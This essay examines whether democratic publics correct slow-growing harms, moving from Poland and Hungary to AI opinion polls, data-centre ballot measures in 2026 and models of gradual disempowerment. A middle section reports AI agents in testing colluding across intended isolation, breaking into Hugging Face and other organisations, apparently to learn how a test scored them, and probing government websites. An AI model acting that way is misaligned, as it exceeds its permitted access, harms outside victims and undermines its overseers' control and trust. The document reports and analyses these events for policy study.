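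This obstacle differs from the ones that delayed action on coal smoke or lead. A voter who wanted cleaner air needed only a substitute for coal, and she did not usually have to put people she feared in power to get it.

### Poland, Hungary and two countries that did not turn back

Polish voters removed Law and Justice in October 2023, after eight years in which it had taken control of the constitutional court and turned public television into a channel for the government. According to the OSCE's *Poland parliamentary elections 2023*, the ruling party had a clear advantage in the election through its influence over state resources and public media. It still came first, with 35.4 per cent of the vote, but its 194 seats fell short of the 231 needed for a majority, while the three main opposition groups won 248 between them, according to an analysis published by the LSE (2023).

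Jacob's experiment was a good guide to how this happened, although its results might seem to imply the opposite. Law and Justice lost only about one vote in twenty between 2019 and 2023, falling from about 8.1 million to 7.6 million, while the total number of valid votes rose from 18.5 million to 21.6 million. Had turnout stayed the same, those 7.6 million votes would have been about 41 per cent of the total. These are net figures, and some people will have switched in each direction, but most of the fall in the party's share came from other people turning out. AP reported that turnout was nearly 75 per cent, the highest since the end of communist rule and well above the 63 per cent of 1989.

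It is much less clear that voters were responding to the erosion itself. They may have been responding partly to inflation, which had passed 18 per cent early that year. In 2020 the constitutional court, by then full of the government's appointees, had banned almost all abortions, which led to some of the largest protests in Poland since 1989. The capture of the court had been a slow and technical story for five years. After the ruling, millions of people could see how it affected them, much as a focusing event can expose an existing harm.

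Voting the government out also repaired less than the opposition had hoped. The president, an ally of Law and Justice, could block new laws, and in 2025 voters replaced him with another candidate the party supported. Judges appointed under the old rules kept their posts, so the capture of the courts outlasted the government responsible for it. Coal smoke, by contrast, starts to clear when people change their fuel.

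Hungary took twice as long. Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in 2010, rewrote the constitution and the electoral law, and won three more elections. In April 2026 he lost to Péter Magyar, who had left Orbán's party two years earlier. bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) gives Magyar's party 141 of 199 seats on a record turnout of 79.6 per cent. Magyar had become famous during a sudden scandal in 2024, when the public learned that the president had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse.

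Orbán's own electoral rules made his defeat larger. Gizińska's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) puts the vote at 53 per cent to 38 and attributes the size of Magyar's majority to a system that rewards the winning party. That majority is large enough to change the constitution (Axios, *Earthquake in Hungary*, 2026), so the new government can undo much more than Poland's could. As an insider, Magyar may also have solved the problem in Jacob's experiment by giving conservative voters someone to vote for who was not a traditional opponent.

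In Turkey, voters punished one step but not the whole series. In 2019 the authorities cancelled the opposition's victory in Istanbul's mayoral election, which it had won by about 13,000 votes. The opposition then won the repeat election by about 800,000. The cancellation was sudden, and everyone could see what had been taken away. Yet, as Yeung notes, voters did not remove President Erdoğan at a later presidential election.

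Venezuelans noticed the harm, blamed the government for it and voted for a change, but the government stayed in power. In 2024 the opposition collected and published tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed that its candidate had won easily. The electoral authorities still declared President Maduro the winner, and he began a new term.

### The harms missing from the list

A comparison of slow harms can include only those that somebody noticed. Suppose a country suffers 100 slow harms in a century, and people eventually notice 30 and correct 20. The other 70 leave no campaigns, inquiries or laws to study, so a historian who studies the 30 will conclude that the country corrected two-thirds of its slow harms, when it corrected only a fifth.

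Leaded petrol shows that this is a practical problem. In 1960 it was harming children in every American city, but a scholar listing the country's slow harms that year would probably have left it out, because the deaths of 1924 were long past and official opinion held that the fuel was safe.

The same selection weakens the conclusion that measurement helps. All four corrected harms were well measured, but they could hardly have appeared in the table otherwise, since measurement is how we know when a harm began and how much damage it did. The comparison between 1925 and 1975 is more informative because it follows the same harm before and after people could measure it. But it is only one case, and carmakers began to need unleaded petrol around the same time.

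The four cases exaggerate how often slow harms are corrected, but they may also exaggerate how long correction usually takes. If an inspector finds a contaminated well and closes it within a month, the harm never grows large enough to become famous. Histories of slow harm are full of long delays partly because short ones are less interesting to read about.

A fairer test would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as all the substances a health agency marked as suspicious in 1960, and follow each one to the present. The list would include false alarms and quick successes as well as failures, but it would still miss any harm nobody suspected in 1960.

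## AI in 2025 and 2026: which harms moved opinion and votes

AI researchers were arguing about how the public would respond to AI accidents long before many had happened. They used the term "warning shot" for an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. If warning shots come first and governments heed them, the public gets a chance to correct course before AI does irreversible damage. Several accidents of roughly this kind happened in 2026, a few months before national elections in the United States.

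### The dispute over warning shots

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group, the computer scientist Rohin Shah estimated about a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would turn out safe without extra work by the people most worried about them. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that faults would appear in weak systems first. His optimism depended more on AI researchers, whom he expected to correct those faults, than on voters.

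In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was less confident. He thought weaker systems would probably misbehave visibly, but that seeing a problem would not guarantee solving it. Even if AI systems seeking power had already done more than $1 trillion of damage, he thought correction only somewhat more likely than not, and put the chance that they would go on to disempower humanity permanently at 40 per cent.

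Others doubted that accidents would help much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), recalled an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, compared with a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm works because everyone who hears it knows that it is acceptable to react, and Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to have that effect. Paul Christiano, in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), thought people might well understand the danger in general terms after some early failures and still not act, because they would depend on the systems and replacing them would be expensive.

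Nate Soares argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that even a disaster probably would not lead governments to restrain AI. COVID-19 had killed millions of people, yet governments had not banned "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought that ban should have been easier, because only a small number of scientists wanted to do the research, whereas some of the world's richest companies want to build AI. His example became a little weaker when President Trump restricted federal funding for this research in May 2025, though that was more than five years after the pandemic began.

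### AI agents break into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could hack. The agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test scored them. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September AP reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government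 websites.

These incidents were sudden, unusual and harmful, which are all features of a focusing event. But they left no wreckage to film and no injured people to interview, and the main victim was a technology company. In this they were more like the accident at Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The developers could say they had found and contained the fault, and critics could answer that the developers had lost control of their own product.

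### Why fear of catastrophe stayed level

The best evidence on how the public responded is a question that the polling firm Ipsos asked for Reuters before and after the incidents. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62 per cent of registered voters in early October 2026 thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. All of these incidents were public by the time interviewing ended on 5 October.

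One possible explanation is that most people who could be frightened by AI already were. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) gave nearly the same figure three years earlier, although that poll asked about a threat to civilisation. In a longer Pew Research Center series with identical wording, concern rose quickly when people first encountered the technology, then stopped rising. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in late 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 per cent by the following summer, and was 50 per cent in June 2025.

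Concern could still have risen, though. Government Technology reports that 58 per cent of respondents feared for the future of humankind and 20 per cent did not, figures that appear to come from the August 2025 survey. The other 22 per cent had no firm view, and a striking event might have persuaded some of them.

Few people may have noticed the incidents, but none of these polls asked whether respondents had heard of them, so the evidence is indirect. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than saw a high risk of job losses, inequality or extinction. Many people may therefore have heard the news and taken it as evidence of a hacking risk rather than an extinction risk. But without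 an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether this level of concern was new.

I find the wording of the question a more convincing explanation.

The question is only whether AI could threaten humankind, so a voter who put the chance at 2 per cent last year and puts it at 20 per cent now would answer yes both times. The figure measures how many people accept the possibility, but not how likely they think it is or how much it worries them.

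Polls taken within a few weeks of each other show how much question wording matters. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a survey from September, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported one from the start of October.

| Poll, autumn 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
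|---|---|---|
| **ABC, Post and Ipsos** (The Pulse of NH) | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| **Reuters and Ipsos** (Reuters) | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters |
| **September survey** (Anadolu Agency) | There is at least a moderate risk | About two-thirds |
| **October survey** (International Business Times) | AI could threaten human survival | Almost three-quarters |

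Reading the first and last rows as a trend would wrongly suggest that fear had more than doubled. The level figure from Reuters and Ipsos is therefore good evidence that the incidents did not convert many doubters, but it does little to rule out other effects.

Opinion on more ordinary harms did move, starting before the summer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, even as more of them used it. In a spring survey by Chapman University, Americans ranked AI harming the political process third among their fears, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Both surveys came before the break-ins, so neither result can be a response to them.

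Worry has grown outside the United States too. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that the share of people worried about AI across 17 countries rose from 49 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent about two years later. Concern varies greatly between countries. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

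### Jobs and the speed of change

Fear of losing one's own job rose more clearly than fear of catastrophe. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of American workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. If Gallup interviewed 500 workers each year (an invented figure), a change of about five points could be chance, so a rise of seven is probably real. But the rise since 2023, when Gallup found 22 per cent, is only five points, because part of the latest increase made up for a dip in between.

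Far more people think that AI threatens workers in general than their own household or job. In the October poll for Reuters, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said so of foreign competition (74 per cent), large corporations (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent). Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) found in June that 53 per cent worried about their own household. The share was 27 per cent for the respondent's own job. These polls asked different groups different questions, but we would expect this order for a harm that most people have read about and few have suffered.

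The 27 per cent may matter more politically than the 84 per cent, because people who expect to lose their own jobs have a strong reason to act, though they don't yet have an obvious demand to make. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard young union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were just starting. When an interviewer asked how policymakers could respond, he said he didn't think anyone had a robust set of answers yet. He mentioned training and rules on layoffs, but admitted it would be hard to establish when automation had caused a layoff.

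Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In an October 2026 poll by AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent held this view, while 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). A single poll can't show whether this view has become more common. It may partly reflect a wider unease about change. In Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026), 83 per cent agreed that the world was changing too fast, the highest share since the firm first asked in 2024.

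### Data centres as the visible harm

Of all the harms that people associate with AI, those from data centres made the most progress from public notice to law. A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones that serve AI use as much electricity as a city. Neighbours can see the building, hear its cooling fans and find out who approved it.

In April 2026 Ballotpedia expected at least five local votes on data centres during the year (*Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, 2026). On 3 November there were 41. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.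 Other outlets give slightly different totals because they count different kinds of measure.

The margins were large. Ohio had more ballot measures on data centres than any other state, and 79 per cent of voters in Sunbury and 87 per cent in Perry backed limits, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta.

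Towns that held a vote are not typical, because someone had to organise the vote. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). National polls nevertheless suggest that other towns would have voted the same way. In an NBC News exit poll cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

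It is harder to say how fast this opposition grew. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found 49 per cent opposed in February and March, but it let people answer "neither", and 30 per cent did, so its figure can't be compared directly with the 76 per cent in November. Pollsters also got different results in the same month. In May, Ipsos found 55 per cent opposed and Gallup found about 70 per cent. The increase from five ballot measures to 41 is better evidence of growth. So is the count in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) of more than 500 places that had adopted bans or pauses before the election.

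People gave mostly local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August survey in which 1,000 adults explained their views in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and the AI industry. Electricity prices probably matter more than the 10 per cent suggests. Residents in several Ohio towns told WVXU that they were already struggling to pay their bills and feared further increases.

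Opponents also had a proposal ready and a venue for it. A statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen Ohio communities draft their measures, many of which banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already held a proposal when the policy window opened. Local rules could still block a vote. Ballotpedia records that officials in Independence, Missouri, refused a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives and that a judge agreed with them. In Joplin, also in Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

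Something similar happened in the Netherlands before the AI boom, so the pattern does not depend on American politics or on fear of AI. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small farming town, approved a very large data centre for Meta. Three months later, a local party that opposed it came first in the council elections. Meta dropped the plan that summer. By then the national government had suspended new permits for the largest data centres.

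### A major factor for 56 per cent, the main one for 1 per cent

In the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres and AI crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* event that AI came last in his post-election survey, with 1 per cent naming it as what drove their vote. Before the election, 3 per cent of respondents in an NBC poll cited by the libertarian magazine *Reason* called AI data centres the country's most important issue.

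These figures are compatible because the polls asked different questions. The exit poll let voters rate each issue separately, so they could call every issue a major factor, and many did. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten voters also called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living. Cygnal's question allowed only one answer, so an issue that many voters rank second hardly shows up, as with Gallup's question about the most important problem.

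The single-choice question also hides overlap between issues. Someone angry that a data centre has raised her electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living", which 47 per cent of registered voters told Ipsos in August they expected to be the most important factor in their vote. The 1 per cent therefore understates how much the issue mattered, and the 56 per cent overstates it.

The effect of data centres on who won is less certain. In the August survey for The Conversation, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people may also adopt the view of a party they already prefer. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that between May and October the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 per cent among people living within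 about a mile of a data centre, and from 53 to 55 per cent nationally. This comes closer to showing an effect of direct experience, but people living that close make up a small part of any national sample, so some of the difference could be chance.

On the other side, Reason mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats had little to distinguish themselves. President Trump was also very unpopular, and Democrats would have gained seats even without this issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted Republican.

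The clearest electoral effect was that politicians changed their positions before anyone voted. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, the state shut down its automatic system. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who promised a full moratorium.

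### What governments did

State legislatures acted on advanced AI before the incidents of 2026, without a disaster to prompt them. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law in December. Both laws mostly require companies to disclose information. Congress had considered stopping states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

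The federal government did less. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 as a modest increase in oversight of the most advanced models within a policy that still favoured deregulation. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed to work with independent auditors. According to Reuters, the accord states no consequences for a company that fails to comply. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by the election.

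The accord came more than two months after the agents broke into Hugging Face, and by then the heads of some AI companies were asking for a slowdown. This was a response of sorts to a warning shot, but it came through executives and officials, while the share of voters who feared catastrophe hardly changed. It also fits what the pessimists expected, because the accord is a promise the companies can break.

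In the October poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI. Voters agreed less about who should oversee it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 24 per cent chose Congress, while 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent the states and 11 per cent the president.

Since the election, most activity has again concerned data centres. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local measures, has asked the state legislature for a 12-month pause and is collecting signatures to put a constitutional amendment to voters in 2027. An industry group has announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and strain on local power and water. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) lists further local votes in Arkansas and North Dakota in December. At the *Newsweek* event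 a week after the election, the reform campaigner Nick Penniman was still calling for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies release them.

### Whether limits on data centres reach lost influence

People worry about losing influence to AI. In the ABC poll, 62 per cent, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. About eight in ten adults told AP and NORC that it was very or extremely important for government to keep AI under human control. These polls suggest that something other than a lack of public awareness is the obstacle to correcting gradual disempowerment.

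The measures that passed do very little about it. A town that bans data centres can still automate its benefits office with software that runs in another state, and its employers can still replace staff. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many of the limits apply only above a certain size or for a set period, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects with existing approval. Those projects may become more valuable because they will face less competition.

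The industry's pledge shows how the demand could fade while the larger harm remains unchanged. If developers pay for their own power, use less water and build quieter cooling systems, they will answer most of the objections raised in the August survey. Similarly, after 1924 the makers of leaded petrol protected their plant workers with better ventilation, while everyone else kept breathing the exhaust.

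The measures could still matter for two reasons. AI needs computing power, so enough local refusals could slow it down everywhere. Mother Jones reports an estimate that developers had cancelled projects worth more than $260 billion in 2026. The campaigns have also created organisations that could take up other issues. According to one website, there are at least 268 local opposition groups in 37 states. Mamo thought that the voters he met "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI", but felt that the world was moving beyond their control. If he is right, they directed a wider grievance at a data centre and may direct it at other things too.

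### Whether new rules have reduced demand

According to the thermostatic model, the public should want less additional regulation once government has supplied some. To test this for AI, a pollster would have to ask people in the same state or country, before and after a law passes, whether there should be more regulation than there is now. None of the polls above was designed this way for California, New York or any other place that has passed rules.

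The data-centre polls could not detect a thermostatic response, because they measure what people want and not how far policy falls short of it. Pollsters ask whether people would oppose a data centre nearby, and a resident whose town has just banned data centres will still say she opposes them. A better question would be whether her town has done too much, too little or about the right amount.

The White House accord is a rough test of whether an announcement is enough to satisfy people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that began the day after the companies signed it, 57 per cent of voters said that the administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all. Demand for correction was therefore still high, even if the accord had reduced it. Some respondents may not have heard of the accord yet, and there is no poll from the week before to show whether opinion changed.

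Britain provides the best comparison over time. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72 per cent of the public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. Parliament had passed no general AI law during that time, so under the thermostatic model, demand for more regulation should rise if people's preferred level of regulation rose. The European Union would be a better test because it adopted its AI Act in 2024, but Europeans have had little new regulation to react to. Many of the Act's duties were to take effect gradually, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the main ones.

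American parties have only recently begun to take different sides on AI. In the AP and NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. If Coggins and colleagues are right that people judge the direction of policy by which party is in power, party control has been too weak a signal to move opinion on AI either way. The signal would become stronger if Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, championed regulation while Trump continued to oppose it.

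## Correction when harm grows fast or the public's influence weakens

Even if concern about AI keeps rising and a party wins office by promising to act on it, the correction may come too late or be too small. In the thermostatic model, government each year closes a share b of the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have. Policy falls behind if the need for it grows too fast or if b falls. Fast growth is easier to analyse because it requires no assumption about how politics will change.

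### When need grows by a percentage

If need rises by the same amount each year, government follows a few years behind and the gap settles at g/b. But harm from a technology can grow in proportion to how much harm there already is, for example if each firm that replaces its staff puts pressure on several others to do the same. Let r be the yearly growth rate of the need for policy (0.05 for 5 per cent). Assume, generously, that people notice all the harm and want exactly as much policy as it requires.

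The unmet share, u, is the gap divided by the amount of policy needed. If need is 100 and government supplies 80, u is 0.2. Over the next year, government closes a share b of the old gap, and new need appears equal to r times the old need. Total need is now 1 + r times as large, so

next year's u = ((1 − b) × u + r) / (1 + r)

The unmet share stops changing when next year's u equals this year's, which happens at

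u = r / (r + b)

The table shows where the unmet share settles for some invented values.

| Yearly growth in need | Unmet share if b = 0.05 | Unmet share if b = 0.25 | Unmet share if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| **25%** | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| **100% (doubling)** | 95% | 80% | 50% |

With b at 0.25, 5 per cent growth in need leaves one sixth of it unmet. That share stays constant, but the gap grows from 17 units when need is 100 to 33 when it is 200. If need doubles every year, the unmet share approaches four-fifths. A government that starts with no gap misses half of the need after one year and 69 per cent after two.

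In the last column, the government supplies each year everything the public wanted the year before. No real government is that responsive, but even this one misses half of a need that doubles yearly, because last year's need is only half of this year's. To do better, it would have to act more than once a year or prepare for harm that has not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor set a higher bar for restrictions based on anticipated harm. In this model, waiting for harm to occur leaves little need unmet when need grows by 5 per cent a year, but much more when it doubles.

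Harm can't keep doubling indefinitely. A practice that affects 1 per cent of jobs would affect 64 per cent after six doublings, and couldn't double again. Once need stops growing, a government with b at 0.25 cuts an unmet share of 80 per cent to below 10 per cent in about eight years. Fast growth by itself therefore delays correction but doesn't prevent it, unless people suffer irreversible harm in the meantime or government stops responding.

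### Why governments might respond less

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that government will become less responsive. States depend on their citizens to pay taxes, staff the ministries and the army, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Firms depend on people too. Pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

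AI could supply much of what governments now get from people. If AI does most of the work, governments can tax AI profits instead of wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers, who today can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

Governments would also be under pressure to make these changes. A country that keeps people in its army and ministries may fall behind a rival that replaces them with AI systems. These systems may cost less than officials and, if the government can control them, they do not take bribes or build up power of their own.

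Once government needs people less, it loses less by ignoring them, which is a fall in b in the thermostatic model. For example, a writers' strike can stop a film studio that has no other source of scripts, but not one that can generate them with AI. Elections would continue, but ministers might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even explain existing law. Replacing a minister would then change less than it does today.

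Demand for correction would probably rise as more people lost work or influence. The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could weaken these people's position further. It would relieve poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Unlike workers, who can strike, people living on state payments would have nothing to withhold. The companies could also spend some of their growing profits on influencing politicians and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades.

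The weakest part of the argument is the claim that governments will respond less to people when they need them less. Dependence is only one reason governments respond. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. The comparison has limits, since retired people paid taxes for decades and most have relatives who still pay them. No democracy has had an electorate that was mostly unnecessary to the economy, so nobody knows how well votes would work without the other sources of influence.

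The argument also assumes that AI can replace nearly everyone whose work the state needs. If soldiers, nurses and electricians remained essential, they could still bargain with the government, though perhaps only for themselves.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes the claim that everyone would lose power, because people own the companies and machines and would receive the income from AI by default. Senior officials and executives would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. If developers learn to make AI reliably do what people intend, the notes rate a loss of power by all of humanity as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people intend.

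This is a serious objection to the prediction that humanity as a whole will lose power, but it gives little support to the idea that the public can correct course. A few hundred owners and officials could keep their power while everyone else's demands go unanswered. Even according to the notes, governments could lose their incentive to look after citizens whose work has no economic value.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests another way for responsiveness to fall. Governments that focus on the most visible problems use up their money and expertise on emergencies. They then hand more decisions to AI and gradually lose the staff who could have questioned those decisions. The argument is conceptual and gives no evidence that this process has begun. In Sahoo's equation for people's capacity to make decisions, delegation and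 disuse reduce that capacity and nothing rebuilds it, so the model assumes the decline it predicts. The paper's one historical check, which uses the American federal budget, puts spending on prevention in 2024 at $92 billion and also at about 52 per cent of all federal spending. These figures cannot both be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year.

### How a fall in responsiveness would unfold

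In an invented example, need rises by 2 a year, and b falls by 0.02 a year for ten years, from 0.25 to 0.05. The gap starts at 8 and takes a long time to settle at 40.

| Year | b | Gap | Policy that government adds in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 24.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 30.5 | 1.5 |
| Long run | 0.05 | 40 | 2.0 |

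By the fifth year, government is adding 30 per cent less policy than at the start, but the gap has grown by only about a sixth. A poll asking whether government was doing too little would show hardly any change. The gap grows mostly after b has finished falling, when the public has already lost most of its influence.

Even when b is 0.05, government eventually keeps pace with the need, though it stays twenty years behind. The permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires b to fall almost to zero, or the harm to become irreversible during the delay. If b is exactly zero, the gap grows by 2 every year without limit.

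### What could keep governments responsive

Rising concern could itself raise b, because politicians have more to lose by ignoring an issue on which people will vote. State legislatures introduced more firearm bills after mass shootings, and in 2026 politicians changed their positions on data centres before anyone had voted. These earlier cases don't measure b, and the extra firearm bills often did not become law, but they suggest that b should not be treated as fixed.

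To see how much this could help, suppose that b rises in proportion to the gap and equals 0.25 when the gap is 8. If need then starts to rise by 8 a year instead of 2, the gap settles at 16, compared with 32 if b stays fixed at 0.25. Suppose instead that need still rises by 2 a year, but reliance on AI makes government five times less responsive for a gap of any given size. The gap then settles at about 18, compared with 40 if concern has no effect on b. In this illustration, concern roughly halves the gap in both cases, but only if people stay concerned for as long as the gap lasts, and Downs expected attention to fade long before then.

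Institutions can continue to respond after attention has faded. Suppose public pressure leads early on to an agency with a legal duty to tighten its rules as the harm grows, and the agency adds 1.5 units of policy a year regardless of who is in office. If need rises by 2 a year, ordinary politics has to supply only the other 0.5. Even with b at 0.05, the gap then settles at 0.5/0.05, or 10, instead of 40. This is a good reason to create institutions while b is still high, although governments can abolish agencies or cut their budgets, and an agency that relies on AI for its own work may lose the ability to judge what it is regulating.

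The right to vote does not depend on economic usefulness, so a citizen who earns nothing has the same vote as a billionaire. Governments can lose elections even when they control public television and state resources, as Poland's did in 2023. A candidate who promises to restore people's influence could win because so many have lost it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that voting would decide less even if it survived, much as the British monarch still appoints the prime minister but has almost no choice about whom to appoint.

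People also have to enforce the result of a vote. In Venezuela in 2024, the government stayed in power after tally sheets showed that it had lost. A government in that position still depends on soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. If it could automate their work, it would find it easier to stay in power.

Slow change leaves time for several attempts at correction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as a reason to leave most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help them. But a 26 per cent yearly chance of success gives a 95 per cent chance of success within ten years only if the yearly chance stays the same. If it instead falls by a quarter each year as the public loses influence, the chance of success within ten years is about 66 per cent, and trying for ever raises it only to about 68 per cent.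 The first three years account for about 49 of those 68 percentage points.

The case for waiting therefore depends on whether people learn how to correct the problem faster than they lose the power to do so. Better knowledge could raise the yearly chance of correction and weaker public influence could lower it, but nobody has measured either effect for AI. The case for waiting is much stronger for research, which may well be easier later, than for laws and institutions that protect the public's influence.

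### Evidence from resource-rich states

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence of how governments behave when they need their citizens less. A rentier state gets much of its income from foreign payments for a resource such as oil. Few people work in the oil industry, and the government can fund itself without taxing everyone else. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the idea to the economist Hossein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran in 1970. He observed that such a government is freer from its citizens and can afford both to buy off pressure groups and to coerce its opponents. Later scholars summarised the theory as "no representation without taxation".

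Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, examined 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or, if they became independent later, in their first year of independence. Countries with more oil income per person spent less of the period up to 2006 as democracies. None of the countries with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic. He also cites a review that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy.

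This does not establish that oil caused the difference. A country with oil may have been autocratic before anyone drilled a well. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tracked changes within each country as its dependence on oil and minerals changed. They found no sign that greater dependence undermined democracy or made transitions to it less complete. In the published version (2011), they argue that earlier studies covered too few years and left out lasting differences between countries, which could have produced a false link.

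*The Big Oil Change*, a reply that Ross co-wrote, used the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil has been a clear obstacle to democracy since about 1980. The paper's explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments of developing countries captured them. This timing fits the theory well, because oil should free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But much else changed in these countries in the 1970s, so the timing alone can't confirm the explanation.

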